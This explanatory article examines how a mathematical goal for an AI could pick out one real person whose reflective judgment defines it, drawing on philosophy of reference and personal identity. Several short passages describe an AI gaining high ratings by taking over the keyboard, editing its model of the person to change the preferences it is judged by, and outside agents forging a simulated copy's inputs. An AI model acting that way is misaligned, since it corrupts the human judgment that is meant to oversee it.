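# Referring to specific real people inside a mathematical definition of preferences

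## What it means for a formal objective to refer to a person

A formal objective is a goal for an AI stated as a mathematical definition. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, have proposed formal objectives that tell the AI, roughly, to bring about whatever one real person would want after long and careful thought. Someone given this instruction in conversation would know who was meant or could ask, but a mathematical definition has to specify the person itself. To do so it needs a pointer, a part meant to pick out one particular thing in the world. The thing it actually picks out is called its referent. Even when the definition is completely precise, the referent may be the wrong person, or not a person at all. How to write a pointer that reliably picks out the intended person is an unsolved problem.

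### Why the definition has a person in it

A goal is usually expressed mathematically as a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is. An AI compares actions by their expected utility, which it calculates by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An action with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 3, so the AI would choose a guaranteed outcome worth 4 instead. This procedure is the same for every goal, so a good goal differs from a disastrous one only in the utilities it assigns to outcomes.

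Few theorists expect designers to succeed in supplying those numbers by listing what is good. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, judges human values too complex to program explicitly, and Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, writes that no satisfactory definition of them exists. The alternative is indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining an AI's goal by what some person or process would conclude. In the typical case, according to the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, the goal refers to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

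A compact version appears in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a text from the blog of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He supposes that some utility function describes his preferences, but that it probably has no simple specification, and that he would not know the specification if it had one. So he defines the function by way of himself. For a person P, the definition reads:

U(w) = how good P would judge world w to be after idealized reflection

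Here w stands for a possible world, a complete way that things could go. Idealized reflection is the thinking P would do with far more time and better tools than life offers, though proposals differ on the details. Someone can write this definition without knowing in advance what is good, but they have to specify who P is.

Christiano also considers a variant in which P judges the AI's possible actions instead of whole worlds. This would leave still more to the reflection, including how to weigh probabilities and what it means to choose well, but the formula would still refer to P.

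Such a definition can be sound even if nobody can calculate U(w). *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* is a blog post about Christiano's best-known construction, in which a model of a human brain reflects for centuries in a hypothetical environment. It compares U to the number of primes below some absurdly large number, such as 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That number is well defined and hopeless to compute exactly, yet mathematicians can estimate it well, and an AI might act on estimates of U in the same way. The comparison addresses the difficulty of computing U, but not the problem of referring to P. Primes are defined in purely mathematical terms, whereas P is a physical human being, so something has to connect the symbol to that person. The AI has only its own model of the world from which to make that connection.

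### Hypotheses and how an AI weighs them

An AI learns about the world only through its observations, such as camera frames, text and sensor readings, which a computer can store as one long string of zeros and ones. In the theory behind most pointer proposals, a hypothesis about the world is a program that reproduces those observations. The tutorial *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* (2012) describes Ray Solomonoff's method, proposed in the 1960s, as an exhaustive search. The method runs every possible program on a universal machine, which is a computer that can imitate any other computer, and keeps only the programs whose output matches the observations.

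Infinitely many programs remain after this, and they make different predictions, so the method needs a way to rank them. The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A simplicity prior weights hypotheses by description length, halving the weight with each extra bit. The standard example is the universal prior, which gives an 8-bit program a starting weight of 1/2⁸, or 1/256.

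In the tutorial's example, a computer has printed 1, 3, 5, 7. One hypothesis is that the nth number is 2n − 1. Another is that it is 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4). Both fit, because the extra product is zero for the first four numbers, but the first formula predicts 9 as the fifth number and the second predicts 33. If the shorter program takes 20 bits and the longer one 30, their weights are 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻³⁰, a ratio of 1,024 to 1. If these were the only two candidates, the AI would give the odd numbers a probability of about 99.9%. If the fifth number were then 33, the longer program would take all the probability, because the first formula would no longer fit the data and the prior affects only the relative probabilities of hypotheses that do.

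Researchers disagree about how far to trust this picture. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives reasons for caution. No computer can carry out the full procedure, and any computable substitute fails on some sequence that a computer could generate. The proof builds such a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a next bit to which the substitute gave a probability of at most one half. Description length also depends on the choice of universal machine. The tutorial treats this as minor, since switching machines changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, the size of a translating program. Sterkenburg replies that this fixed number becomes negligible only as the data grow without limit. For a given sequence, the right pair of machines can make the difference arbitrarily large. This is a problem for a pointer to a person, which has to work on one finite body of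 data about one individual.

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity makes the method good at prediction. Its guarantees hold because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class, and the same predictors have other mathematical representations in which program length plays no special role. Researchers in this area still usually use the simplicity prior to model an ideal reasoner, but the assumption that the shortest program is the true one is a convention with some arguments behind it, not a theorem.

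This machinery works without any concept of a person. The tutorial counts it as an advantage that representing everything as a binary sequence removes the need to handle complicated concepts such as "daughter". It adds that a picture or video of your daughter is not your daughter, but a record of the positions of all her particles throughout her life really is. Philosophers might dispute the last claim, but even if it is right, that record would be an unlabeled part of a vastly larger computation. An AI could therefore predict a woman's every word from a hypothesis in which nothing obviously corresponds to her. The problem of finding what a goal refers to inside a model built from different or unknown terms is called ontology identification.

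### Alice

Suppose Alice designs an AI whose objective should use her judgment, so P in the formula stands for her. The world that the AI must model also contains many other things that resemble her. She has an identical twin, and an actor who has studied her for months plays her in a film. There are years of recorded video and email, and perhaps some brain scans. There may also be simulations of her, now or in the future, on computers she has never heard of.

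The twin and the actor are lookalikes, meaning that each may satisfy a description of Alice without being Alice or a copy of her. A good enough simulation is a simulated copy, which is a computation that reproduces her mental processes. The recordings are only data about her, but an AI that has nothing except data to go on may have trouble distinguishing them from her. A pointer that amounts to "the woman with this face" also picks out the twin, and one that amounts to "whoever talks and moves like this" also picks out the actor during a performance. In ordinary speech, the name "Alice" easily excludes both lookalikes because speakers and listeners already share an understanding of whom they mean.

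### Which world, which object, what time, what reading

Making U(w) refer to Alice requires four decisions, and a designer can get any one wrong even if the others are right.

A definition that uses Alice as the judge must specify which world she comes from, a choice that is easy to overlook. The formula assigns a number to every world w, including worlds in which Alice was never born and worlds in which the AI has altered her brain so that she adores everything. If the judge is Alice as she is in w, the worlds with the altered Alice score highest, and the AI has a reason to bring one about. The judge should therefore come from one fixed world, the actual one, and assess all the others. But the AI does not know which world is actual. It has many weighted hypotheses that all reproduce its observations, and Alice may differ between them or be missing from some.

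The pointer must also pick out the right object within a single world. It has to refer to Alice and not to her twin, the actor, the archive of recordings or a simulation, and it has to specify what counts as part of her. Her brain seems essential, but much of her considered judgment may depend on her notebooks and on the friend she calls before any large decision.

Alice would make different judgments at eight, on the day she finishes the design, and at ninety. After a year of talking with the finished AI, her judgments would also reflect its influence. The definition therefore has to specify a time, but it can't use the phrase "the day she finishes the design" to pick out a time in a physical model that doesn't represent days or designs.

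The last thing to specify is what the AI reads from her once it has found her. Candidates include what she says, chooses, feels or would conclude after reflection. Sotala proposes that human values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function, a concept from the theory of learning by reward. If so, reading them would be a matter of neuroscience. U(w) uses what she would conclude after reflection. One of the field's philosophical problems that Petersen lists is that nobody knows how to determine the content of a system's values from its physical or computational structure, and a brain is such a system.

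### Why finding Alice does not yet give her preferences

Suppose the AI has found the right Alice at the right time and can predict what she would do in every situation. It still does not know what she wants, as Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They model a person as a reward function R, which scores what she does by how much she wants it, and a planner p, the mixture of skill, habit and bias that turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and any reward function can explain any behaviour given a suitable planner, such as one that ignores R and always produces that behaviour. If Alice drinks tea every morning, she may like tea and choose what she likes, detest it and systematically choose what she detests, or want nothing and drink by reflex, and watching her for more mornings will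 not show which is true. If every reward function remains possible, then any policy the AI adopts will, under some of them, fall short of the best achievable result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. A simplicity prior does not solve the problem, because in any reasonable programming language, absurd pairs of planner and reward, such as the reflex, are among the simplest that fit her behaviour, and negating both parts of the sensible pair gives another that is about as simple. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because human bias and human opinions about bias are so detailed.

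The solution is to add an assumption about how what an agent wants relates to what it does. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a normative assumption because observation alone cannot supply it. It may not have to be long. *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, a follow-up to the result, sketches a short procedure that searches an agent's code for one component that scores histories and another that acts on the scores. If it finds both, it returns the scoring component as the agent's reward function. On a human brain this version would find nothing and return zero, and whether a richer version could do better is an open question. Any such procedure has to examine the inside of the agent, so something else must first locate Alice's brain. The formula U(w) itself assumes that Alice's verdict after reflection expresses what she wants.

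### Why theorists study definitions that no current system contains

Today's language models have no pointer to Alice or to anyone else. Developers first train a neural network to predict text. People or other models then rate its answers, and an optimization procedure adjusts the network's parameters to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. The ratings enter as numbers, so if Alice's twin rated in her place, the procedure would use the twin's ratings in the same way. Any goals the network ends up with are spread across its parameters, and no one wrote them down as a formula. No one knows how to train a system to maximize a function that exists only as an abstract definition, either.

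Christiano thinks it unlikely that very capable AI systems will simply calculate the expected utility of each action and take the best one. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) wrote that he did not consider his construction an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He valued it as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

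Such precision is useful even to people who never intend to implement the definition, because critics can look for cases where it picks out the twin. Feedback training gives them no such definition to test. It works without specifying whose judgment counts, which may do little harm for a supervised chatbot. But if a system can get high ratings by other means, such as taking over the keyboard, it matters a great deal whether its goal concerns Alice or the ratings entered under her name.

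## Description, causal history and position as ways of singling someone out

A speaker can tell a stranger which woman Alice is by describing her, using her name, or pointing at her. Philosophers have studied these ways of referring for decades, mostly without considering machines, and each has a counterpart in a formal objective.

A description becomes a predicate, a condition D(x) that is true of only some objects in the AI's model of the world, and the pointer is "the x for which D(x) is true". A name refers to someone through its causal history, the events that led people to call her Alice, for example. This history becomes a path through a causal model, a network of events with arrows running from causes to effects. The pointer starts at some event, such as the typing of "Alice" into a file, and follows the arrows backwards until it reaches her. Pointing at someone depends on her position,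 which becomes an index, an address relative to the AI itself, such as "three metres in front of this camera, now".

### Strawson's duplicate region

A predicate's meaning does not depend on who evaluates it or where, which makes it seem the natural choice for a mathematical definition. The philosopher P. F. Strawson gave a reason to doubt that a predicate is enough to single someone out. His book *Individuals* (1959) is partly about our ability to direct thought and speech at particular things in the world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*.

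*Transcendental response* (2022), a university handout on the book's first chapter, begins with a hearer who has to work out which thing a speaker is talking about. If he knows only that Mahler was an Austrian composer, he can tell Mahler from Brahms, whom he knows to be German, but not from other Austrian composers. The name alone won't help him much, since people share names and names get corrupted or swapped. Strawson argues that no quantity of further facts, such as that Mahler wrote the Sixth Symphony, married Alma Mahler and died in 1911, guarantees that the hearer will identify the right person. The argument runs as follows, with Alice in Mahler's place.

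1. A purely general description mentions only qualities and relations. It contains no "this", "here", "now" or "I", and no name that depends on them.
2. For all anyone knows, some distant region of the universe duplicates everything around us, including people, their histories and their relations to one another.
3. If such a region exists, every purely general description that fits Alice also fits her duplicate. Extra detail doesn't help, because the duplicate shares it.
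4. A description singles out an individual only if exactly one individual fits it.
5. So nobody can guarantee that a purely general description of Alice, however long, has a unique referent.

A formal objective that refers to a person only through a predicate is purely general in this sense. Even a predicate that contains every email Alice ever wrote is general, since her duplicate wrote the same emails. If Alice and her duplicate both satisfy D(x), "the x for which D(x) is true" has no definite value, so neither does U(w).

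The conclusion is only about what can be guaranteed. Strawson does not claim that a duplicate region exists, and he accepts that context usually makes even a vague description good enough in ordinary conversation. But the possibility of a duplicate is harder to dismiss as too remote to plan for when an AI has a simplicity prior. A program that sets the size of a universe to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is barely longer than one that sets it to 10⁸⁰, so the prior does little to rule out worlds big enough for close duplicates to arise by chance.

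An objector can also dispute premise 3. Two regions might match inside but have different surroundings, such as a galaxy next to only one of them. A description that included the galaxy would then fit only one Alice. But the designer would have to know whether the galaxy was next to her own region, and she couldn't find out if the regions match as far as anyone in them can see.

### Black's two spheres

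In that example a sufficiently long description exists, even though nobody is able to write it. Black (1952), in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, describes a universe where no such description exists. It contains only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile in diameter, with the same temperature and colour. The article is a dialogue about whether two things can have all their properties in common. Speaker B, who thinks they can, offers the spheres as his example.

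Speaker A calls one of the spheres *a*, and B asks which one he means. A says that each sphere is at some distance from the other and at no distance from itself, but that is equally true of both. He then suggests that they occupy different places. B replies that in this universe the only reason to call the places different is that different spheres occupy them, so the places cannot be used to tell the spheres apart. Defining *a* as the sphere that a visitor, if one came, would mark first with red paint does not help either. B compares this to asking someone to consider the first daisy on his lawn that a child would pick, if a child came. No daisy yet fits that description better than any other. If a visitor arrived, one sphere would be on his left and he could name it, but by then the universe would have changed.

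Black extends the example to people by imagining a universe in which everything that happens also happens at the same distance on the opposite side of a central point, so that there are two Battles of Waterloo and two Napoleons. An Alice in this universe would have a counterpart across the centre. Even a predicate that described the entire state of the universe, down to the last particle, would be true of both women.

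A objects that nobody could verify the difference between the doubled universe and a single one. B answers that evidence can establish that there are two things without distinguishing them, as when two similar magnetic poles very close together produce a field characteristic of a pair. To avoid this conclusion, other philosophers have held that Black's world contains one sphere in two places at once. In *Back to Black* (Calosi and Varzi 2014), a sequel to the dialogue, B objects that A cannot distinguish such a world from one with a single sphere in a single place. The view therefore adds nothing to A's original denial that two indiscernible things could exist. It would give a predicate a unique referent again, but only by counting the two Alices as one woman. It is a separate question whether it would matter which of two exact duplicates an AI consulted.

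### Anchoring a description in what is present

Strawson's own reply to the duplication argument is that we do not rely on general descriptions alone. We can point at what is in front of us, and pointing settles which scene we are talking about. For things outside the scene, Strawson requires a link between the description and something the speaker can point at, as Bayne (2005) explains in *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound*.

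Suppose someone listening to a symphony calls Mahler "the composer of this music". Another man far away may have composed the same notes, but the listener still refers to Mahler, because "this music" is the music in the room. Similarly, "the woman who typed the file on this disk" picks out Alice by her connection to a particular disk.

To ensure that such links are available, Strawson holds that all particular things belong to one framework of space and time, in which each has its own location. According to the handout, he argues that we must accept this to make sense of how we identify things, rather than deducing it from anything more basic. A designer can't make the same assumption on an AI's behalf, because the AI's hypotheses only have to reproduce its observations and need not arrange the world in a single space.

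Pointing also doesn't fully determine what someone is referring to. In another of the handout's examples, a speaker says that Mahler wrote the Sixth Symphony, "which is that music now playing", but the performance is so garbled that it matches a piece by somebody else. The speaker presumably still means Mahler's symphony, because the description did more than the pointing to determine the reference. Similarly, a camera aimed at Alice is also aimed at her face, her jacket and the chair behind her. An index therefore needs a predicate, as in "the person within three metres of this camera". This predicate only has to distinguish Alice from things like the chair, rather than from every similar woman in the universe.

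### Names and the histories behind them

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name can refer to someone without any description that fits only that person. As Holton (2005) summarizes his account, an initial baptism attaches the name to its bearer, and speakers then pass it on. Each new speaker intends to use it for whoever the previous speaker used it for. A baptism here is any act that introduces a name, with or without a ceremony. According to *The Links of Causal Chains*, the central idea is that names refer because of how they originate and spread, not because one thing uniquely satisfies a description.

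In Kripke's example, someone overhears the name of the physicist Richard Feynman in a marketplace. He may know nothing that distinguishes Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist, and may later forget where he heard the name. He can still refer to Feynman, because the chain of speakers leads back to Feynman.

Causal history singles out Alice in two cases where predicates fail. Her twin has the same face, but their parents named only one of the girls Alice. Her duplicate in a distant region may also be called Alice, but nothing the duplicate or her neighbours did helped put the name into this AI's files.

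Turning the chain into a path through a causal model is harder. Tracing the arrows back from the typed word "Alice" leads to Alice, but also to the keyboard, the power station, the typist's schoolteachers and the Sun. In Kripke's account, the speakers' intentions determine which of these causes belong to the chain. Intentions aren't labelled in a model of physical events, so the designer has to specify in some other way which arrows to follow and where to stop. Chains can also go wrong. If a clerk mixes up two files, people may go on using a name in good faith for a woman who never had it.

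The path also needs a starting point. If the distant region contains a duplicate file, then "the person at the far end of the chain behind a file with this content" again fits both women. The definition has to refer to *this* file, the one the AI has. Some proposals start the path at the AI itself and trace it back to whoever built the AI. They use causal history to identify the person, but they still rely on position to specify where the path starts.

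### Why no description can replace "I" and "now"

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, explains why replacing "this AI" with a description of the machine, however detailed, would leave something out. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose referent depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

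No description of Perry can take the place of "I" in that explanation. Suppose he had thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. Believing that this philosopher was making a mess would have made him stop only if he also believed "I am that philosopher", which uses "I" again. The description might not even be true of him, because he could have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to another store. "I am making a mess" would still have been correct.

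The same happens with time. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon sits in his office until he realizes that it starts now. Perry thinks it plausible that other indexicals reduce to "I" and "now", so that "that is Gilmore Lake" amounts to "what I see now in front of me is Gilmore Lake". Neither "I" nor "now" seems to reduce to the other. An index for an AI would then need to specify both the machine and the moment it starts from.

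Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know everything about what their world is like. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and learning more facts about the world would not help, since they already know them all. Similarly, an AI with a complete and correct model of the world could still not know which of the machines in the model it was.

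Lewis represents the missing knowledge with centred worlds, an idea he credits to the philosopher W. V. Quine. A centred world is a possible world together with a marked inhabitant, or a marked point in space and time. Each of the two gods knows which world is actual but not which inhabitant he is. A man who lies awake wondering whether it is 3:49 knows who and where he is but not what time it is, so the centre has to mark a moment as well as a person.

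The difference affects decisions. In Lewis's version of an example from Perry, Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory in a library and has narrowed the possibilities to two. If he is the amnesiac at Stanford, the way out is down, and if he is the one in Harvard's Widener Library, it is up. If both men go down, the Stanford man escapes and the Widener man does not, all in the same world. A utility function that scores whole worlds gives this one a single number, although Lingens cares a great deal which of the men he is. Lewis says decision theory needs very little change to handle this. Probabilities and utilities attach to centred worlds instead of worlds, and the calculation stays the same.

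Some philosophers deny that indexicals are essential. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), Ruth Millikan argues that an agent does not generally have to take into account the relation between an indexical and its referent when it acts. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have also challenged Perry, and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* argues that Perry's response to them also works against others who deny that indexicals are essential. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still maintains that there are some, at least in the sense he intended. Meanwhile, the theory of centred worlds has gained support. Robert Stalnaker did the most to develop the rival theory, which uses worlds without centres, but according to Ninan, in *Self-Location and Other-Location*, he has come to accept a modified version of the centred one. Much of this dispute is about how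 beliefs explain action, whereas a designer wants an index to fix a referent. Strawson's argument supports that use whichever side is right about action.

### The AI's own inputs as the anchor

An AI has no need of the word "I" if it has something else to count from, and the obvious candidate is its stream of inputs. Let w* be the actual world and c* the place and moment in it where the AI is receiving those inputs. Let R be a relation such as "is the person typing at the terminal that supplies them". The pointer becomes:

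P = the person who stands in relation R to c* in w*

The formula for U(w) does not change. Once the pointer identifies P, the worlds that P judges do not need centres of their own.

The AI will be uncertain about w* and c*, and it can weight the possibilities as it weights everything else. If it gives equal probability to sitting in front of Alice and sitting in front of her twin, then a world that Alice would rate at 10 and the twin at 2 has an expected utility of 6. (This assumes that the two women's ratings share a scale, which is a problem in its own right.)

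This does answer the duplication argument. An AI in a duplicate region would have the same inputs and formula, but each AI's formula would refer to the woman at its own terminal, just as two people can both say "I" and refer to different people. Neither AI has to know which region it is in. The anchor also fits hypotheses that reproduce the AI's observations by simulating a world, because such a program has to specify where in that world the observations arise and so already contains a centre. If a program reproduces the observations without simulating a world, it may not contain a centre, and then c* has nothing to refer to.

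The harder part is choosing R. Lewis asked a similar question about what allows someone to have beliefs about one particular other person. He answers that in nearly all cases the believer must be acquainted with that person, meaning that the believer's states depend extensively on the other person's, in a way suited to the reliable transmission of information. We have this relation to our friends, to authors we have read and to the driver of the car ahead. The description "the shortest spy" does not express such a relation. A stranger who has given us his germs and made us late by causing traffic jams does not thereby have this relation to us either, however much he has changed our lives.

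Alice's typing meets Lewis's condition, and the power station that keeps the AI running does not. But a colleague who dictates to Alice also meets it, as does the actor when the AI watches the film. Lewis accepts that which relations count is often vague and varies with context. That vagueness is acceptable in a theory of belief, but the definition of U(w) requires a single P.

Even an exact relation may pick out something unexpected. Lewis borrows a case from the philosopher David Kaplan in which a man sees his own reflection and thinks the person he is watching has his pants on fire, without realizing the pants are his own. An AI could be similarly wrong about its own camera. If someone has connected the camera input to a video player, "the woman in front of this camera" may refer to nobody, even though the AI sees Alice clearly.

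The definition has to apply the index once, at a fixed moment, and keep the result. If the AI instead works out "the person at this terminal now" again each evening, P becomes the cleaner who sits down there after Alice has gone home. If the designers copy the AI to a server in another city, the copy's P may be a stranger. Kripke's baptism has the same structure, since someone points at a child and names her once, and later speakers need only preserve the reference.

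### What an address costs

A simplicity prior penalizes every extra bit, so it matters how many bits a pointer to one person would take. There are about 8 billion living people, and n bits can number 2ⁿ things. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, 33 bits are enough to give each person a different number, which is little more than four characters of ordinary text.

If Alice is number 5,120,334,817 on the designer's list, the AI needs the same list in the same order to identify her. Her number also takes one more bit to specify each time the length of the list doubles. These are the bit counts for several kinds of list, rounded up to whole bits.

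| What the address chooses among | How many | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 33 |
| Everyone who has ever lived | roughly 100 billion | 37 |
| People alive today on a million duplicate Earths | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 53 |
| Cubic metres in the observable universe | roughly 4 × 10⁸⁰ | 268 |
| Cubic metres within ten metres of the AI | about 4,200 | 13 |

None of these addresses includes a time. Choosing one second from an eighty-year life takes another 32 bits. In an infinite world, no fixed number of bits is enough to give every place its own address.

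Unlike the other rows, the last row starts from the AI, so it takes 13 bits however large the rest of the universe is. Locating the AI also takes bits, possibly hundreds in a large universe, but a hypothesis that simulates a world already includes them to specify where the observations arise. A pointer that reuses this location does not need to specify it again.

Specifying the cubic metre that Alice is in does not single her out, because a desk may be in it too. The AI also needs a program that can go through its model of the world and recognize which parts of it are people. Nobody has written this program, and its length would have to be added to the 33 bits.

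## Lookalikes, exact copies and copies under someone else's control

A wrong referent can ruin an objective or make no difference to it, depending on what the referent is. If the pointer in U(w) misses Alice, it may pick out a lookalike, such as her twin, or an imperfect model, which is a computation that gives roughly the answers Alice would give. It may also pick out an exact copy, which has the same mental state as Alice at the chosen moment and changes by the same rules from then on. Or it may pick out an exact copy whose surroundings are controlled by someone else, who decides everything the copy sees and hears.

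Suppose the AI must choose between two worlds, X and Y, and whoever the pointer picks out rates each from 0 to 10. The ratings might look like this:

| Referent | Rating of X | Rating of Y | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 9 | 4 | X |
| Her twin | 3 | 7 | Y |
| An imperfect model of Alice | 8.8 | 4.1 | X |
| An exact copy with Alice's inputs | 9 | 4 | X |
| An exact copy with controlled inputs | 1 | 10 | Y |

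The twin wants different things from Alice. The controlled copy wants what Alice wants, but she has read a forged report that X ends in famine, and Alice would have given the same ratings if she had read and believed it. A more detailed description of Alice might exclude the twin, but it wouldn't stop someone from showing the copy a forged report.

### How good a model has to be

An imperfect model of a person is a problem even when the pointer picks out the right person. An AI that has found the real Alice can't have her reflect for centuries, so it has to estimate what she would conclude. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects to Christiano's construction on these grounds, citing the statistician George Box's warning that all models are wrong.

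Arbital's *Faithful simulation* counts an imperfect simulation of a person as adequate if using it in place of the original gives nearly the same expected value. It rules out a perfect match because the brain is almost certainly a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. Small random errors may do little harm, but a small systematic one could turn the simulated person into a psychopath, for example if every simulated synapse released slightly too much serotonin.

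In a comment on the Arbital text, Christiano suggests testing a model by how hard it is to tell apart from the original using only inputs and outputs. Ideally, the modeller would try to fool an equally competent distinguisher. He calls this a starting point with many subtleties. One limitation is that the distinguisher can only compare answers that both Alice and the model can give, so it can't check what the model says after centuries of reflection, which the real Alice will never finish.

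The AI's search for the best world also magnifies errors. Suppose a million candidate worlds all have a true value of 5, and the model's ratings contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated world will then score nearly 10, with the excess over 5 due entirely to error.

There may be no sharp line between a model and a copy. *Nonperson Predicates* compares an AI that predicts people to the astronomers who deduced Neptune's existence from the orbit of Uranus. They had to model where a simplified Uranus would be at each moment. An AI that predicts Alice very well might similarly contain something close to a copy of her. If the pointer picked out that model, the AI could edit it and so change the preferences it is judged by.

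### Why an exact copy can be harmless

Let f map everything that reaches Alice's senses from a fixed moment onwards to her final rating. Let i(w) be the inputs that the definition prescribes for judging world w, such as a quiet room, a full description of w and as much time as she wants. Then U(w) = f(i(w)). The case for accepting an exact copy is as follows.

1. The objective uses its referent only to obtain f. The referent's location, material and name do not appear in the formula.
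2. An exact copy starts in Alice's mental state and changes by the same rules, so her function is also f.
3. The definition prescribes i(w), so the inputs are the same whichever woman the pointer picks out.
4. Alice and the copy therefore give every world w the same rating, which makes U the same function.
5. The AI chooses by its probabilities and U, so it takes the same actions in either case.

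If brains are partly random, Alice and her copy may give different ratings, but each rating will have the same probability for both of them, so the definition can use the average rating.

The copy may not be Alice, but that doesn't affect the argument, just as it doesn't matter which of two identical calculators adds up a bill. Selfishness doesn't affect it either. The copy believes she is Alice, so when she looks for herself in the description of w, she looks for the same woman Alice would.

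### Where the argument stops applying

Premise 3 fails if the definition uses whatever its referent comes to say. Whoever controls the copy's surroundings then controls the inputs, and f turns false inputs into bad ratings. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) describes how an agent with far greater resources could simulate the person, work out what she will say, and alter her environment without her realizing it. The agent could also run her a thousand times with different forged reports and keep the one that produced the answer it wanted. Its motive would be to influence any AI that relies on her.

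A designer can protect a definition from someone who controls a copy of Alice by taking the copy's mental state at one moment and specifying everything that reaches her afterwards, as Christiano's construction does with its hypothetical environment. The controller then gains nothing by interfering after that moment. Earlier interference can still do harm, but the woman it alters is no longer an exact copy of the Alice the designer meant.

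Later histories can also diverge without anyone intending it. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a man with a failing heart stays on Earth while a machine makes an exact replica of him on Mars. The original has a few days to live and the replica has forty years. If this happened to Alice, the two women would soon give different answers, because only one of them would be facing death.

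A prescribed environment can also go wrong if it is detailed enough to have its own history. *CCS* makes this criticism of QACI, a proposal in which the AI works out how a past user would have answered a different question. QACI simulates the modern world, including its AI development, so people inside the simulation might launch a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) before the user finishes answering.

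Premise 1 fails if the objective also specifies whom to benefit. Let V(w) be how well P's life goes in w. An AI whose pointer picks out the replica on Mars would maximize V by looking after the replica, even if Alice were starving on Earth. Parfit argues that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, which might console Alice if she cared mainly about having a future. But he also says that when he pinches himself, his replica feels nothing, and the replica's comfort would not relieve Alice's hunger. The same problem arises if the AI takes verbal instructions instead of ratings. Alice and her copy might both say "give me back my house", but each would be asking for the house to go to herself.

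### Two later people with an equal claim to be Alice

If a definition refers to Alice at a later time, and she has been copied by then, there may be no fact about which person it refers to. *Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) discusses a case from the philosopher David Wiggins in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life.

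It is hard to believe that the man does not survive, since he would have survived if only one half had made it. Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. The man can't have survived as just one of the two people, because the halves are exactly alike and nothing makes him one person rather than the other. The two also don't seem to be a single person with a divided mind once they live at opposite ends of the earth and might not recognize each other. If they together composed the original man and then fought a duel, it would be unclear whether two or three people were fighting.

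Parfit concludes that the man's relation to each of the two contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. One man cannot be identical to two different people, so identity is not what matters. The question of which one he is need not have an answer, and nothing important depends on it.

A formula can't leave the question open in this way. Suppose surgeons divide Alice into two people at forty, and the objective uses what "Alice" concludes at sixty. Perry (1972) describes two people with an equal claim to be a man called Jones, who are already thinking about different things while still in hospital. After twenty years of living apart, the two Alices might disagree about a great deal. If the pointer means "the person at sixty who is identical to Alice", then either nobody fits or two people do, and U(w) is undefined.

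Lewis tried to show that identity could still be what matters in survival. As Parfit explains in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Lewis held that two people existed all along and shared their stages before the split. A stage is a person during a brief period, considered as part of the whole person who lasts a lifetime. Parfit replied that a later stage belonging only to the second person would then give the first person what matters in his survival, and asked, "isn't this the wrong person?"

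Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, considers two people who share a single stage until they split, after which one soon dies and the other lives for many years. He answers Parfit that neither could have wished for their own survival alone. Before the split, the shared stage does the thinking for both, so no thought can be on behalf of only one of them. If they don't know about the split and think "let me survive", "me" works like a description that should fit exactly one thing but doesn't. They can both want at least one of them to survive, which Lewis calls the weak desire, or both to survive, the strong desire. He thinks the weak desire is the important one, because the person who lives on clearly has what matters in survival even though the strong desire is unmet.

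If Alice writes "me" into an objective before the split, she faces the same ambiguity. She could ask the AI to satisfy at least one of her successors, in which case it would score each world by the higher of their ratings. If she asked it to satisfy both, it would use the lower. Suppose the eastern Alice rates world X at 10 and the western Alice rates it at 0, while both rate Y at 6. The AI would choose X using the higher ratings and Y using the lower ones. Lewis's argument for the weak desire doesn't help her decide between these requests, because it concerns what counts as surviving, not whose judgment an AI should follow.

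Parfit also objects that Lewis counts an apparently ordinary person as two only because of what will happen later. This is a practical problem for a pointer, because an AI could change how many people its pointer refers to this year by arranging for someone to divide Alice next year. Lewis can reduce the problem by counting people as one if they have shared all their stages so far, but he accepts that predictions about them may still be ambiguous.

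A pointer can avoid the difficulty by referring to a stage of a person. Lewis mentions that "me" might refer to the stage doing the thinking, and *All the World's a Stage* defends the view that names ordinarily refer to stages. Only one stage is sitting at the desk when Alice finishes the design, even if several people later develop from it. If the definition takes that stage's mental state and prescribes the inputs, it doesn't need to settle which later woman is Alice.

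### Which date and which branch

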